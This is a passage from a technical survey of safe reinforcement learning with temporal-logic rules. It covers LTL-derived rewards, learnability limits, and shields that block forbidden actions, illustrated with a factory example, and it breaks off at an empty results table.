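The result requires an environment with finitely many states and an LDBA of the kind suited to computing probabilities. Q-learning must also keep trying every action in every state while its learning rate falls in a suitable way, and γ must be above γ′, which depends on the environment's unknown probabilities. With the values 0.99 and 0.99999, a policy that always satisfies the rule but visits a marked state only once every 2,001 days earns 0.33, less than the gamble.

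Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a small grid. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In one task, it has to reach a safe cell and stay there without ever entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carries a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell, and the learned policy takes a detour that avoids this risk entirely. In a second task, the robot travels between its charger and a baby and alerts an adult if the baby wakes. The LDBA for this task has 47 states, and the product has 940. Bozkurt and colleagues did not run any other algorithm for comparison. The first task has only 80 product states, but training took 100,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, or up to ten million steps in total.

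Hahn and colleagues instead give each run a small probability of ending in a goal state worth 1 whenever it reaches a marked state. A run with infinitely many marked states reaches the goal with probability 1, and delays don't reduce its value because there is no discounting. If γ = 1, the formula above gives the same values, with 1 − γ_B as the probability of ending. Bozkurt and colleagues object that Q-learning without discounting can get stuck. For example, if every entry in the Q-table starts at 1, the updates may never lower any of them.

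Bozkurt and colleagues credit Hasanbeig and colleagues with the first reward based on an LDBA, in 2018, but argue that this version can miss a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty. In their later paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that, for finite MDPs, maximising their reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the probability of satisfying the formula. They say their algorithm still produces a "best available" policy if the formula is impossible to satisfy. They also use neural networks for environments with continuous states, but for these they have only experiments and no such guarantee.

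### Sparse rewards

A reward that comes only at marked states gives the agent little to learn from. If a task has several stages, an agent that starts by acting at random may never finish them all, and until it does, it gets no reward to tell better actions from worse ones.

One remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each product state a number Φ, the potential, which is higher the closer the state is to success. Each step then earns an extra

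γΦ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q)

If Φ is bounded, the discounted extra rewards over an infinite run sum to −Φ(s₀, q₀). This changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. For the rule "serve each of ten customers at least once", Φ could be the share of customers served so far. With γ = 0.95, the agent then gets an extra reward of 0.095 as soon as it serves the first customer, long before it has served all ten. A plain bonus for progress would be simpler, but if the automaton has a loop, the agent might circle it forever to collect the bonus.

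A second remedy is to replay each step from other automaton states. The environment does not depend on the automaton, so one real step shows what would have happened in every automaton state. Suppose the factory produces with dirty energy on a day with no announcement and no alert pending. The transition table gives three samples:

| Automaton state before | Automaton state after | Result |
|---|---|---|
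| q₀: no alert pending | q₀ | no violation |
| q₁: alert pending | q₂ | violation |
| q₂: violated | q₂ | already violated |

The agent can update its estimates for all three, although only the first happened. This works with Q-learning, which can learn from steps its current policy would not have taken.

Hindsight experience replay changes the goal instead of the automaton state. If a robot was supposed to reach one place and ended up in another, the algorithm stores the run again as a successful attempt to reach the place where the robot ended up. The agent's input must include the goal for this to work.

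Graded satisfaction replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. In signal temporal logic, an extension of LTL, each label has a margin that is positive if the label holds and negative if it does not. "Always" takes the minimum margin over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "not" changes the sign. Suppose the rule is that emissions never exceed 5 tonnes a day. A factory that emits 3, 3 and 6 tonnes over three days scores −1, and one that emits 9 tonnes every day scores −4. Both break the rule, but the scores let the agent distinguish the smaller violation from the larger one.

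Unlike potential-based shaping, graded satisfaction can change which policy is best. For example, a policy that always scores 0.1 keeps the rule in every run. Another policy scores 4 in half its runs and −1 in the rest. Its average is higher, at 1.5, but it breaks the rule whenever it scores −1.

### Two recent experiments

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) combines several of these ideas in an algorithm called ACQL. ACQL extracts from each automaton state the goals that would move the task forward and the safety conditions that must hold to avoid failure. The goals become part of the agent's input, which makes hindsight replay possible. The agent also learns a separate estimate of the worst margin it will reach on the safety conditions from now on. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward among those whose estimated worst margin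 is above zero.

The ACQL paper compares its method with two others on three simulated robots, a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The logical options framework learns a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step. The other baseline is a reward machine with shaping and replay from other automaton states, and it ends a run after a violation. Each method was trained five times for 5 million steps (the options framework got 5 million for each of its policies), and each result was tested in 16 runs of 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for the point mass, the quadcopter and the ant, in that order.

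| Task | ACQL | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal, then another | 83.8 / 100 / 98.8 | 98.8 / 98.8 / 91.2 | 0 / 0 / 1.2 |
| Reach two goals in any order | 98.8 / 92.5 / 98.8 | 100 / 92.5 / 76.2 | 61.3 / 0 / 2.5 |
| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 100 / 95 / 85 | 0 / 15 / 8.8 | 3.8 / 2.5 / 3.8 |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60 / 97.5 / 87.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 / 0 |
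| Loop between two goals and always avoid a region | 62.5 / 82.5 / 77.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Logical options do about as well as ACQL when there is no forbidden region, but almost always fail when there is one, despite the large penalty. The reward machine does badly on nearly everything, so shaping and replay were not enough in these environments.

Much of ACQL's advantage comes from hindsight replay. Without it, the average success rate on all tasks except the loop falls from 91.5 to 12.9 percent. The baselines did not have this technique, and according to the paper, adding it would require substantial changes to them. ACQL's use of the worst margin to measure safety also matters. Replacing it with a discounted sum of costs reduced success on tasks with a forbidden region from 75.4 to 4.6 percent.

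ACQL still provides no guarantee for an individual run, because it only requires the *expected* worst margin to be positive. A policy whose worst margin is 1 in nine runs out of ten and −1 in the tenth has an expected margin of 0.8 but breaks the rule 10 percent of the time. The ACQL paper proves that the method converges to an optimal policy in finite environments, and states that this policy never violates the safety condition if that is possible. But the trained ant failed in 15 percent of its runs on the simplest task with a forbidden region. ACQL also works only for rules with a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes the phase-out rule FG ¬dirty. One policy also controlled a real robot arm in a storage cabinet, after succeeding in all 16 simulated runs.

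In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. In their version, PPO-LTL, automata detect violations of several rules and assign a cost to each violation. A penalty weight rises as long as the total cost exceeds a set limit. The researchers tested PPO-LTL in CARLA, a driving simulator, and in a simpler environment where a robot moves between coloured zones, and they trained each method three times.

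In CARLA, a strict version of PPO-LTL had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for ordinary PPO. A looser version completed 23.6 percent of the route on average, compared with 1.3 percent for PPO. Training took slightly longer with PPO-LTL, about 235 seconds instead of 226 in the zones environment.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently reduces safety violations, but their results only weakly support this. The two collision rates have standard deviations of about 0.11 across three training runs, almost as large as the difference between them. Without the rule against collisions, the collision rate was 0.159, hardly worse than with it. A variant that penalised only collisions, with no temporal rules, completed 26.9 percent of the route, more than either version of PPO-LTL, although its results varied widely. In the zones environment, ordinary PPO hit the wall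 in 3.7 percent of cases and the two versions of PPO-LTL in 4.3 and 4.7 percent. The experiments show that automata can supply penalties to a standard algorithm with little computation, but not that the temporal rules made the driving safer.

### No fixed number of samples is enough

Bozkurt's theorem guarantees that the agent learns the best policy in the limit, but does not bound the number of steps it needs to find a good one. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that for most formulas no algorithm can guarantee such a bound in advance.

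They use a standard definition of successful learning, "probably approximately correct". Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the algorithm must take N samples and then, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. It may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

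The proof uses two small MDPs. Each can be pictured as a broken production line with two possible treatments, one that repairs the line and one that wrecks it for good. Each day, the chosen treatment takes effect with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. The formula is F repaired. Treatment 1 repairs the line in the first MDP, and treatment 2 repairs it in the second. Always choosing the right treatment satisfies the formula with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one satisfies it with probability 0.

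The agent may experiment as much as it likes and start again with a broken line whenever it wants. But with probability at least (1 − p)^N, nothing happens in N trials. The agent then has no information about which MDP it is in, so in at least one of the two it will fail to find a near-optimal policy with probability at least ½. Its overall probability of failure in that MDP is at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this at or below δ, it needs

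N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this requires 16 samples if p = 0.1, 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No N chosen in advance is large enough for every p.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not "finitary". A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number of days H, the first H days of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. The emission cap for a single ten-day period is finitary, with H = 10. The delivery rule is not, because an order that the factory never fills may arrive after any number of quiet days. The proof applies to this rule if the wrecked line leaves an order open forever and there are no orders in the other states. The agent then satisfies the rule with probability 1 exactly when it repairs the line. Every non-finitary formula allows a similar construction. For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues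 prove that learning with a guarantee is possible, by reducing the problem to an ordinary reward over a fixed number of steps.

Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety rules and for rules of the form "eventually reach a goal". They do not require N to be polynomial, so even an enormous number of samples would not help if it had to be fixed without knowing p. They also prove that for some LTL formulas, no reward machine with discounted rewards has the right optimal policies for all transition probabilities. This explains why no fixed γ is above Bozkurt's threshold for all transition probabilities. Finally, they show that no translation of safety rules into discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the rule.

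These are worst-case results, and a particular environment may be much easier. The alert rule is not finitary, for example, but the factory can always keep it by using clean energy, and establishing this takes no samples. The results matter most when a rare event decides whether the agent succeeds, which is common in safety problems.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms, including those of Hahn and of Bozkurt. On the two-treatment problem, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. The number of samples Bozkurt's algorithm needed to find a near-optimal policy 90 percent of the time rose steeply as p fell, and the other algorithms behaved similarly.

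### Ways around the result

Since the theorem covers all environments and all non-finitary formulas, one way to get a guarantee is to assume more about the environment. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that gives a guarantee if the user supplies the smallest transition probability. In the repair example, knowing that p is at least 0.01 would make 161 trials enough for δ = 0.1. Fu and Topcu's (2014) method instead requires knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. Both assumptions are reasonable for a well-understood machine. For a new one, the smallest probability may belong to a failure that nobody has seen yet, so the guarantee would depend on the user's guess.

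The guarantee can also be weaker. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) takes a time budget and returns a policy together with the ε it achieved. That ε may be 1, in which case the guarantee gives no information about the policy.

Other researchers change the objective. They can make the rule finitary, for instance by requiring delivery within thirty days and applying the rule only to a fixed period. They can also discount the temporal operators, as Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, so that distant events count for less. Bozkurt's reward with fixed discount factors is also a changed objective, since it matches the original formula only in the limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such objectives can be learned with a guarantee. That guarantee would cover the discounted objective, but the policy could still do badly on the original rule, as the policy with one marked state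 every 2,001 days illustrates.

More recent work replaces discounted rewards with the average reward per step. One such paper, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), cites a translation of LTL objectives into average rewards that preserves optimality. The translation cannot just count marked states, because Hahn's gamble would still score higher than the reliable policy, 0.5 to 0.1. Average rewards remove the need to choose a discount factor, but the impossibility result still applies. Yang and colleagues point out that learning with average rewards also has no guarantee without further assumptions about the environment.

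### Accepting the penalty

Even an agent that has learned the best policy for its reward may break the rule, because breaking it can earn more reward. Suppose the reward machine for the alert rule subtracts 5 from the reward for each day of dirty production during an alert. On a day when the factory makes one unit, dirty energy saves 3, so clean energy is the better choice. On a day when it makes three, dirty energy saves 9, so the optimal policy is to use it despite the alert, for a net gain of 4.

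A fine above 9 would prevent this, because dirty energy never saves more than 9 in a day. But to set the fine, the designer has to know how much a violation can save. If the cost of a clean unit rose from 5 to 8, dirty energy would save up to 18 a day, and a fine of 10 would no longer be enough on days when the factory makes two or three units. A reward based only on the formula, like Bozkurt's, avoids this trade-off but gives the factory no reason to make a profit, and adding profit to the reward brings the trade-off back.

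A very large penalty does not fully solve the problem either. In the logical options framework, agents failed at least 85 percent of the time on tasks with a forbidden region, even though the penalty of 1,000 should have been large enough to deter unsafe steps.

A fine also doesn't prevent violations while the agent is still exploring. Replay from other automaton states reduces the number of violations, because the agent can learn from dirty production on an ordinary day what the fine would be for doing the same with an alert pending. But on the day an alert arrives, dirty production breaks the rule in every automaton state, so the agent can discover the fine for that day only by breaking the rule.

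## Blocking forbidden actions with a shield

A shield removes or replaces forbidden actions before they take effect, so it can prevent violations during training, which penalties cannot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields for learning agents, taking the idea from earlier work on software that responds continuously to its surroundings. Its shield aims to ensure that no run allowed by the model of the environment breaks the rule, however unlikely the run.

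### How to compute a shield

The construction starts from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment.

1. Translate the rule into a DFA with a "violated" state.
2. Write an abstract model of the environment. For each state and action, it lists the states that may come next, without probabilities. It can leave out whatever has no bearing on the rule, but it must include everything that can really happen.
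3. Form the product of the automaton and the abstract model.
4. Mark every product state in which the automaton is in "violated". Then mark every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state. Repeat until a pass marks nothing new.
5. In every unmarked state, allow exactly those actions that can lead only to unmarked states.

In symbols, let Post(x, a) be the set of product states that may follow x under action a, and let D₀ be the set of violated states. Step 4 computes

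Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {x : Post(x, a) ∩ Dₖ ≠ ∅ for every action a}

The product has finitely many states, so the sets stop growing at some final set D. Step 5 then gives

Allowed(x) = {a : Post(x, a) ∩ D = ∅}

Könighofer and colleagues note that this calculation takes time proportional to the size of the product's graph. Computer scientists describe it as solving a game in which the environment plays against the agent, and call the unmarked states the winning region.

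### The factory's shield

For the alert rule, the abstract model tracks only the day's announcement and leaves out stock, demand and prices. Any announcement may follow any other. The product has 3 × 3 = 9 states, and the rule is violated in three of them. The factory can always use clean energy, so the procedure marks no other states, and looking one day ahead is enough for this rule. When an alert is in force, the shield blocks the three actions that make one, two or three dirty units and allows the other five.

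Suppose we add a ninth action to the factory, which starts a two-day batch of dirty production that the factory cannot stop. The model must also record whether a batch is still running from the day before, which doubles the product to 18 states. Six of these states are violated. The first pass marks three more, all with a batch running, and the second pass marks none.

| Batch from yesterday | Automaton before today | Announcement | Result |
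|---|---|---|---|
| running | no alert pending | alert | marked |
| running | alert pending | alert or none | marked |
| running | no alert pending | none or all-clear | unmarked, batch finishes |
| running | alert pending | all-clear | unmarked, batch finishes |
| none | no alert pending | none or all-clear | clean and one-day dirty production allowed, new batch blocked |
| none | alert pending | all-clear | clean and one-day dirty production allowed, new batch blocked |
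| none | no alert pending | alert | only clean production or none allowed |
| none | alert pending | alert or none | only clean production or none allowed |

The shield blocks the factory from starting a batch on a Monday with no alert, even though the batch would probably break no rule. An alert may come on Tuesday morning, and the factory would then be in the state in the table's first row, where it can no longer avoid a violation. The shield still allows dirty production for a single day. A three-day batch would need one more marking pass, because the factory could be committed two days before the alert arrives.

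Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the controller can reopen it, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The product for this problem has 602 states.

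### Why the shield is safe and no stricter than necessary

Suppose the start state is unmarked. Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action, because otherwise step 4 would have marked it. Allowed actions lead only to unmarked states, and no unmarked state is a violation. By induction, the agent never breaks the rule and never runs out of allowed actions. This holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it applies to an untrained agent as well as a trained one.

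The second guarantee is least interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if any shield that guarantees safety must block it too. A blocked action might lead to a marked state. In a marked state that is not yet a violation, every action might lead to a state marked in an earlier pass. If the shield allowed the action, a violation could therefore follow within finitely many steps, whatever the agent did next.

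Both proofs depend on the abstract model. Alshiekh and colleagues show that every blocked action has a positive probability of leading to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far. The action might still have been harmless in the real environment.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it is forbidden. Both enforce the same rule, but they affect learning differently.

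With a pre-shield, the agent in effect learns in a smaller MDP, which is the product MDP without the blocked actions. Algorithms that converge in ordinary MDPs therefore still converge, provided the agent can observe the shield's state. The learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues mention that versions of PPO and deep Q-learning can do this.

A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that was designed without a shield in mind. During training, though, someone has to decide which action gets the reward. Suppose the agent chooses three dirty units while an alert is in force, and the shield substitutes three clean ones. If the algorithm credits the profit to "three dirty units", the agent learns that this choice is as good as the clean one and may keep making it. The agent may still make the choice even if the algorithm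 penalises it, so the shield must stay in place after training in either case.

When a shield replaces the agent's action, Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action carried out. They also warn that replacing actions can slow exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first allowed one. The agent can then update its estimates for several actions after a single step. Their convergence argument holds only if the rule for choosing replacements stays the same throughout training.

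### From the first experiments to current tools

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took at most about two seconds to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

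The results also depended on how the shield was set up. In the larger grid, only the agent that submitted a ranking of three actions and wasn't penalized for corrections found the best path. Agents that submitted a single action or were penalized learned worse paths. The test conditions also favored the shields. The grid worlds came with exact models, and the *Seaquest* shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

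Könighofer and colleagues' 2025 review describes a later test with a delivery drone that must avoid buildings and a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone was trying to cause a collision. In results averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a reward similar to the shielded agent's. The shielded agent reached its reward level in a fraction of the time and never collided, because the shield handled the hardest part of the task and left the agent less to learn.

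Until recently, using a shield required a good deal of programming, because Tempest, a program that computes shields, produced a table that users had to read into their own training code. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, which connects Tempest to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement-learning environments. The user supplies a model in the language of the model checker PRISM, a safety property, and a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. TempestPy calculates the lowest achievable risk after each action and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold, which is zero for absolute safety and higher if some risk is acceptable. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones.

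In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. It soon learned to do so reliably with a zero-risk shield, but without a shield it was still being caught at the end of training. They generated the model for this test automatically, using their own collection of grid environments. For other environments the user has to write the model, which they say can take considerable effort. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small state spaces. Könighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced methods handle billions of states, partly by dropping features irrelevant to safety. Goodall and colleagues offer another open-source library, MASA-Safe-RL, with tutorial notebooks that cover the steps from a labelled MDP to a shielded agent.

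### Continuous states and actions

A robot's position and speed are real numbers, so no table can list all its states. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) write the rule and the robot's movements as a formula with real-valued variables. Before deployment, a program checks that for every possible combination of observation and shield memory, at least one action satisfies the formula. During operation, the shield replaces a forbidden action with the closest allowed one.

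Checking a shield in advance can find problems that testing misses. One of Kim and colleagues' shields never ran out of allowed actions in 500 test episodes, but the check showed that it could. For rules with memory, such a check is not guaranteed to finish. Kim and colleagues make it feasible by assuming that the robot's movements are predictable and by limiting rules to finitely many regions and a fixed time window.

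They tested their shields on a simulated robot that has to reach a target among unknown obstacles, using distance sensors. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target and the percentage that ended in a collision, averaged over five sets of 100 runs.

| Shield | Trained policy: target / collision | Same policy without sensor data: target / collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 3 | 22 / 78 |
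| Collision rule | 87 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Collision rule and ban on loops | 90 / 0 | 47 / 1 |
| Both rules and closest safe action | 92 / 0 | 69 / 1 |

With the collision rule alone, the policy without sensor data stopped crashing, but it failed to reach the target in 60 percent of its runs. The robot often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. Banning it from repeating an action in the same place within a set period helped it get away. The remaining collisions happened because the shield's own sensors measure distances in a limited number of directions, and its guarantee covers only the obstacles they detect.

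Checking formulas during operation also takes time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured an overhead of 31 to 40 times for a shield that ran at every step, although it changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions. They therefore first prove in which regions of the input space the neural network already acts safely, and run the shield only in the rest. Leaving the shield out would be risky. Their five best policies for one task had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verification program found inputs for each policy on which it acts unsafely.

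### Over-caution

An absolute shield treats a one-in-a-billion event the same as one that happens every day. In the factory, the chance of an alert on any given morning is only 0.1, but the shield never allows a two-day batch. The factory could therefore never make a product that requires two-day batches.

If the authorities promise never to issue an alert on the day after an all-clear, the modeller can make the model more precise by deleting that transition. The shield then allows batches to start, but only on all-clear days. If no such fact is available, the designer can instead accept a small probability of violation.

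Shielding can also make learning worse. Könighofer and colleagues point out that experiencing unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a strict shield may keep it from finding the best policy. The experiments above mostly show shielding improving learning, but their tasks were small, and avoiding danger was a large part of the problem.

### When the model is wrong

A more common objection is that shields need a model, and people often use reinforcement learning because they don't have one. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that a model is unavoidable if the set of safe actions depends on the state, because the shield needs a description of that dependence. But the model can be much simpler than the environment. The factory's shield needs no probabilities, prices or demand figures, so the agent still has plenty to learn.

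This works well where engineers understand the dangers well, but a simple model can still be wrong. Suppose the authorities break their promise and issue an alert the day after an all-clear, while a batch is running. The factory then breaks the alert rule even though the shield has worked as designed. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield also stops blocking actions from then on. It only has to work in environments that fit the model, so their game counts any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the agent and treats every later action as allowed.

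Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a shield that changes when its assumptions about the environment fail. Its specification, in a restricted form of LTL called GR(1), lists these assumptions separately from the rules that the agent must keep. When a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If no strategy can keep all the rules under the weaker assumptions, the system weakens the rules too. It then computes a new shield.

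One test of the adaptive shield uses a mine pump that must run after high water and stay off after methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules, so the repaired rules require pumping only when there is no methane. Over ten training runs, agents with the adaptive shield always satisfied the repaired rules and earned an average reward of −765. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules also satisfied them but earned −1,018. Agents with a fixed shield that let any action through when the rules allowed none earned −747 but never satisfied the repaired rules.

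The perfect score is measured against the repaired rules, which are weaker than the ones the engineers wrote. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the observed events and that some strategy can satisfy it, and people can read the changes. But giving up some protection against flooding to prevent explosions is a safety decision, and here a program made it during operation. Pausing the agent can also be harmful, for example if it is driving a car.

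### Rules that something must happen

A shield of this kind cannot enforce the delivery rule, because that rule's automaton has no "violated" state to keep the agent away from.

A shield can, however, keep the goal reachable. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it arrives. If the agent also keeps trying every allowed action with some small probability, it will eventually reach the goal. An agent that is still exploring meets this condition, but a finished policy that always takes the action it rates highest may not. Georgescu and colleagues' shield has the same limit, since it ensures that the agent can still reach its goals but doesn't guarantee that it will.

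Forcing the agent to act is harder than blocking an action, because a rule without a deadline doesn't specify when the shield should step in. If the agent must eventually make a delivery and the shield forces it to do so on day 20, the agent might have delivered by itself on day 21. One approach is to assign separate penalties to interventions and violations and weigh them against each other.

A simpler solution is to set a deadline, which turns the delivery rule into a safety property. If six units are due by tomorrow evening and the warehouse is empty, the shield allows only actions that make three units today, because the factory can make at most three a day. The model must then limit how much customers can order. If they could order ten units a day, no policy could meet every deadline, and the procedure would mark even the start state.

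## Shields that allow some risk or must learn the model

An absolute shield needs at least one action that rules out a violation, and sometimes there is none. Suppose the factory has three slots for two-day batches of dirty production, with no alert in force at the start of any slot. It may leave the first two slots empty, but a contract requires it to fill the third. An alert arrives on the second morning of a batch with probability 0.1, and the factory then breaks the alert rule. The marking procedure from the previous section marks the third slot, then the second and the first, so no absolute shield exists. The shield could instead allow only the least risky action in each state, but then the factory would always leave the first two slots empty, even if some extra risk were acceptable.

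Goodall and colleagues say that absolute safety is also too strong a requirement when the environment's exact behaviour is unknown, when a neural network only approximates it, or when the agent observes only part of the state.

### Limiting the total risk

The weaker requirement is that the agent reach a bad state with probability at most p. A bad state is a product state in which the automaton is in "violated". The limit applies to each run, including training runs, so with p = 0.2, a thousand runs may include about 200 violations.

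Let V(x) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from product state x. It is the smallest solution of

V(x) = 1 if x is bad, and otherwise the minimum of Q(x, a) over all actions a

Q(x, a) = Σ P(x, a, x′) V(x′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. Q(x, a) is the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Dynamic programming finds these values, just as it finds the best reward. Some policy meets the limit exactly when V is at most p in the start state.

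In 2020, Jansen and colleagues proposed a simple local rule, which Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, restate. The rule compares an action's risk with that of the safest action available. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows action a in state x if

δ · Q(x, a) ≤ V(x)

and otherwise substitutes one of the safest actions. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the minimum risk.

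In the factory, V is 0.1 at each of the three slots because of the compulsory batch. Filling the first slot has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than twice the minimum, so the shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. The numbers are the same at the second slot, so the shield allows that batch too. But three batches break the rule with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If the limit is 0.2, only one optional batch is acceptable. With twenty optional slots instead of two, the shield would still allow every batch, and the total risk would be 0.89.

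A fixed threshold on Q, like the one in TempestPy, has the same weakness. With a threshold of 0.2, it allows both optional batches because each has a risk of 0.19 when considered alone. The shield has to remember whether the factory has already used the first slot. (The probabilities here are those of an example by Heck and colleagues, who use an abstract MDP.)

The local rule can also be too strict. If V(x) is 0, the shield blocks every action with any risk unless δ is 0. An additive version avoids this by allowing actions whose risk exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed amount, but these amounts can add up too.

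### Why no shield can do everything

An absolute shield makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit p strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield does both.

The proof uses only five states. In factory terms, suppose an alert is in force, and tomorrow's demand will be low or high with probability 0.5 each. The factory then produces once, with clean or dirty energy, and dirty energy is certain to break the rule. The limit is p = 0.5.

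| At low demand | At high demand | Probability of a violation | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 0 | yes |
| dirty | clean | 0.5 | yes |
| clean | dirty | 0.5 | yes |
| dirty | dirty | 1 | no |

Suppose demand turns out to be low and the agent chooses dirty energy. If the shield blocks this choice, it interferes with the policy in the second row, which is safe. If the shield allows it, it must block dirty energy at high demand, because otherwise the policy in the last row would get through. But blocking dirty energy at high demand interferes with the policy in the third row, which is also safe.

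The probability of a violation depends on what the agent would do in both cases, but the shield observes only one of them. This problem disappears when p = 0, because a single risky choice on any possible path makes the policy unsafe. Someone with the finished policy can also calculate its total risk in advance, but a shield for a learning agent has to work without access to the policy, which keeps changing.

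### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Any shield with a risk limit must therefore involve a trade-off. Heck and colleagues first define two shields based on opposite assumptions about the cases the shields do not observe.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in those cases. It keeps a running total of the extra risk on the path so far. Each choice adds Q(x, a) − V(x) multiplied by the probability of reaching the current state. (If the agent randomises, Q is the average over its actions.) The shield allows a choice if the total stays at or below p − V(start), and otherwise restricts the agent to the safest actions.

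With three slots and p = 0.2, the factory's budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Filling the first slot adds 0.09, which is within budget. Filling the second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, which exceeds the budget, so the shield blocks it.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent takes the greatest possible risk wherever the shield is not monitoring it. It adds up how much risk the agent's choices have avoided compared with the worst case, and allows a risky choice only once this total is large enough. In the example, the worst-case risk is 0.271, and the agent must first reduce it by 0.071. The shield therefore blocks a batch in the first slot. Leaving that slot empty reduces the risk by 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, which is enough to let the factory fill the second slot.

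Both shields work here, but not in the example with random demand. There, the optimistic shield allows dirty energy at both low and high demand because each choice adds only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the agent can break the rule with certainty. The pessimistic shield blocks dirty energy in both cases. In general, the optimistic shield never changes a safe policy but may allow an unsafe one, while the pessimistic shield always keeps the agent within the limit but may block safe policies.

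A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the demand example, it might allow dirty energy with probability up to 0.3 at low demand and up to 0.7 at high demand, or use any other two limits that add up to 1. Each pair of limits gives a different saturated shield, and somebody has to choose one.

Heck and colleagues use the agent's own behaviour to decide which actions to allow. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's choices. They add each choice to the shield if even the riskiest policy the enlarged shield allows would meet the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. If the log begins with dirty energy at low demand, that choice uses up the whole allowance, and the shield will never allow dirty energy at high demand. The shield approaches saturation as the log grows, though it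 may never reach it.

An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each run. It must not update during a run, because it could then approve the agent's use of dirty energy whether demand turned out low or high, so the risk in that run would be 1.

### How much the safe shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem with a limited battery. The table covers agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each pair of percentages gives the probability of reaching a bad state and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

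| Environment | Limit | Risk without a shield | Absolute shield | Additive local rule | Online shield | Shield from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
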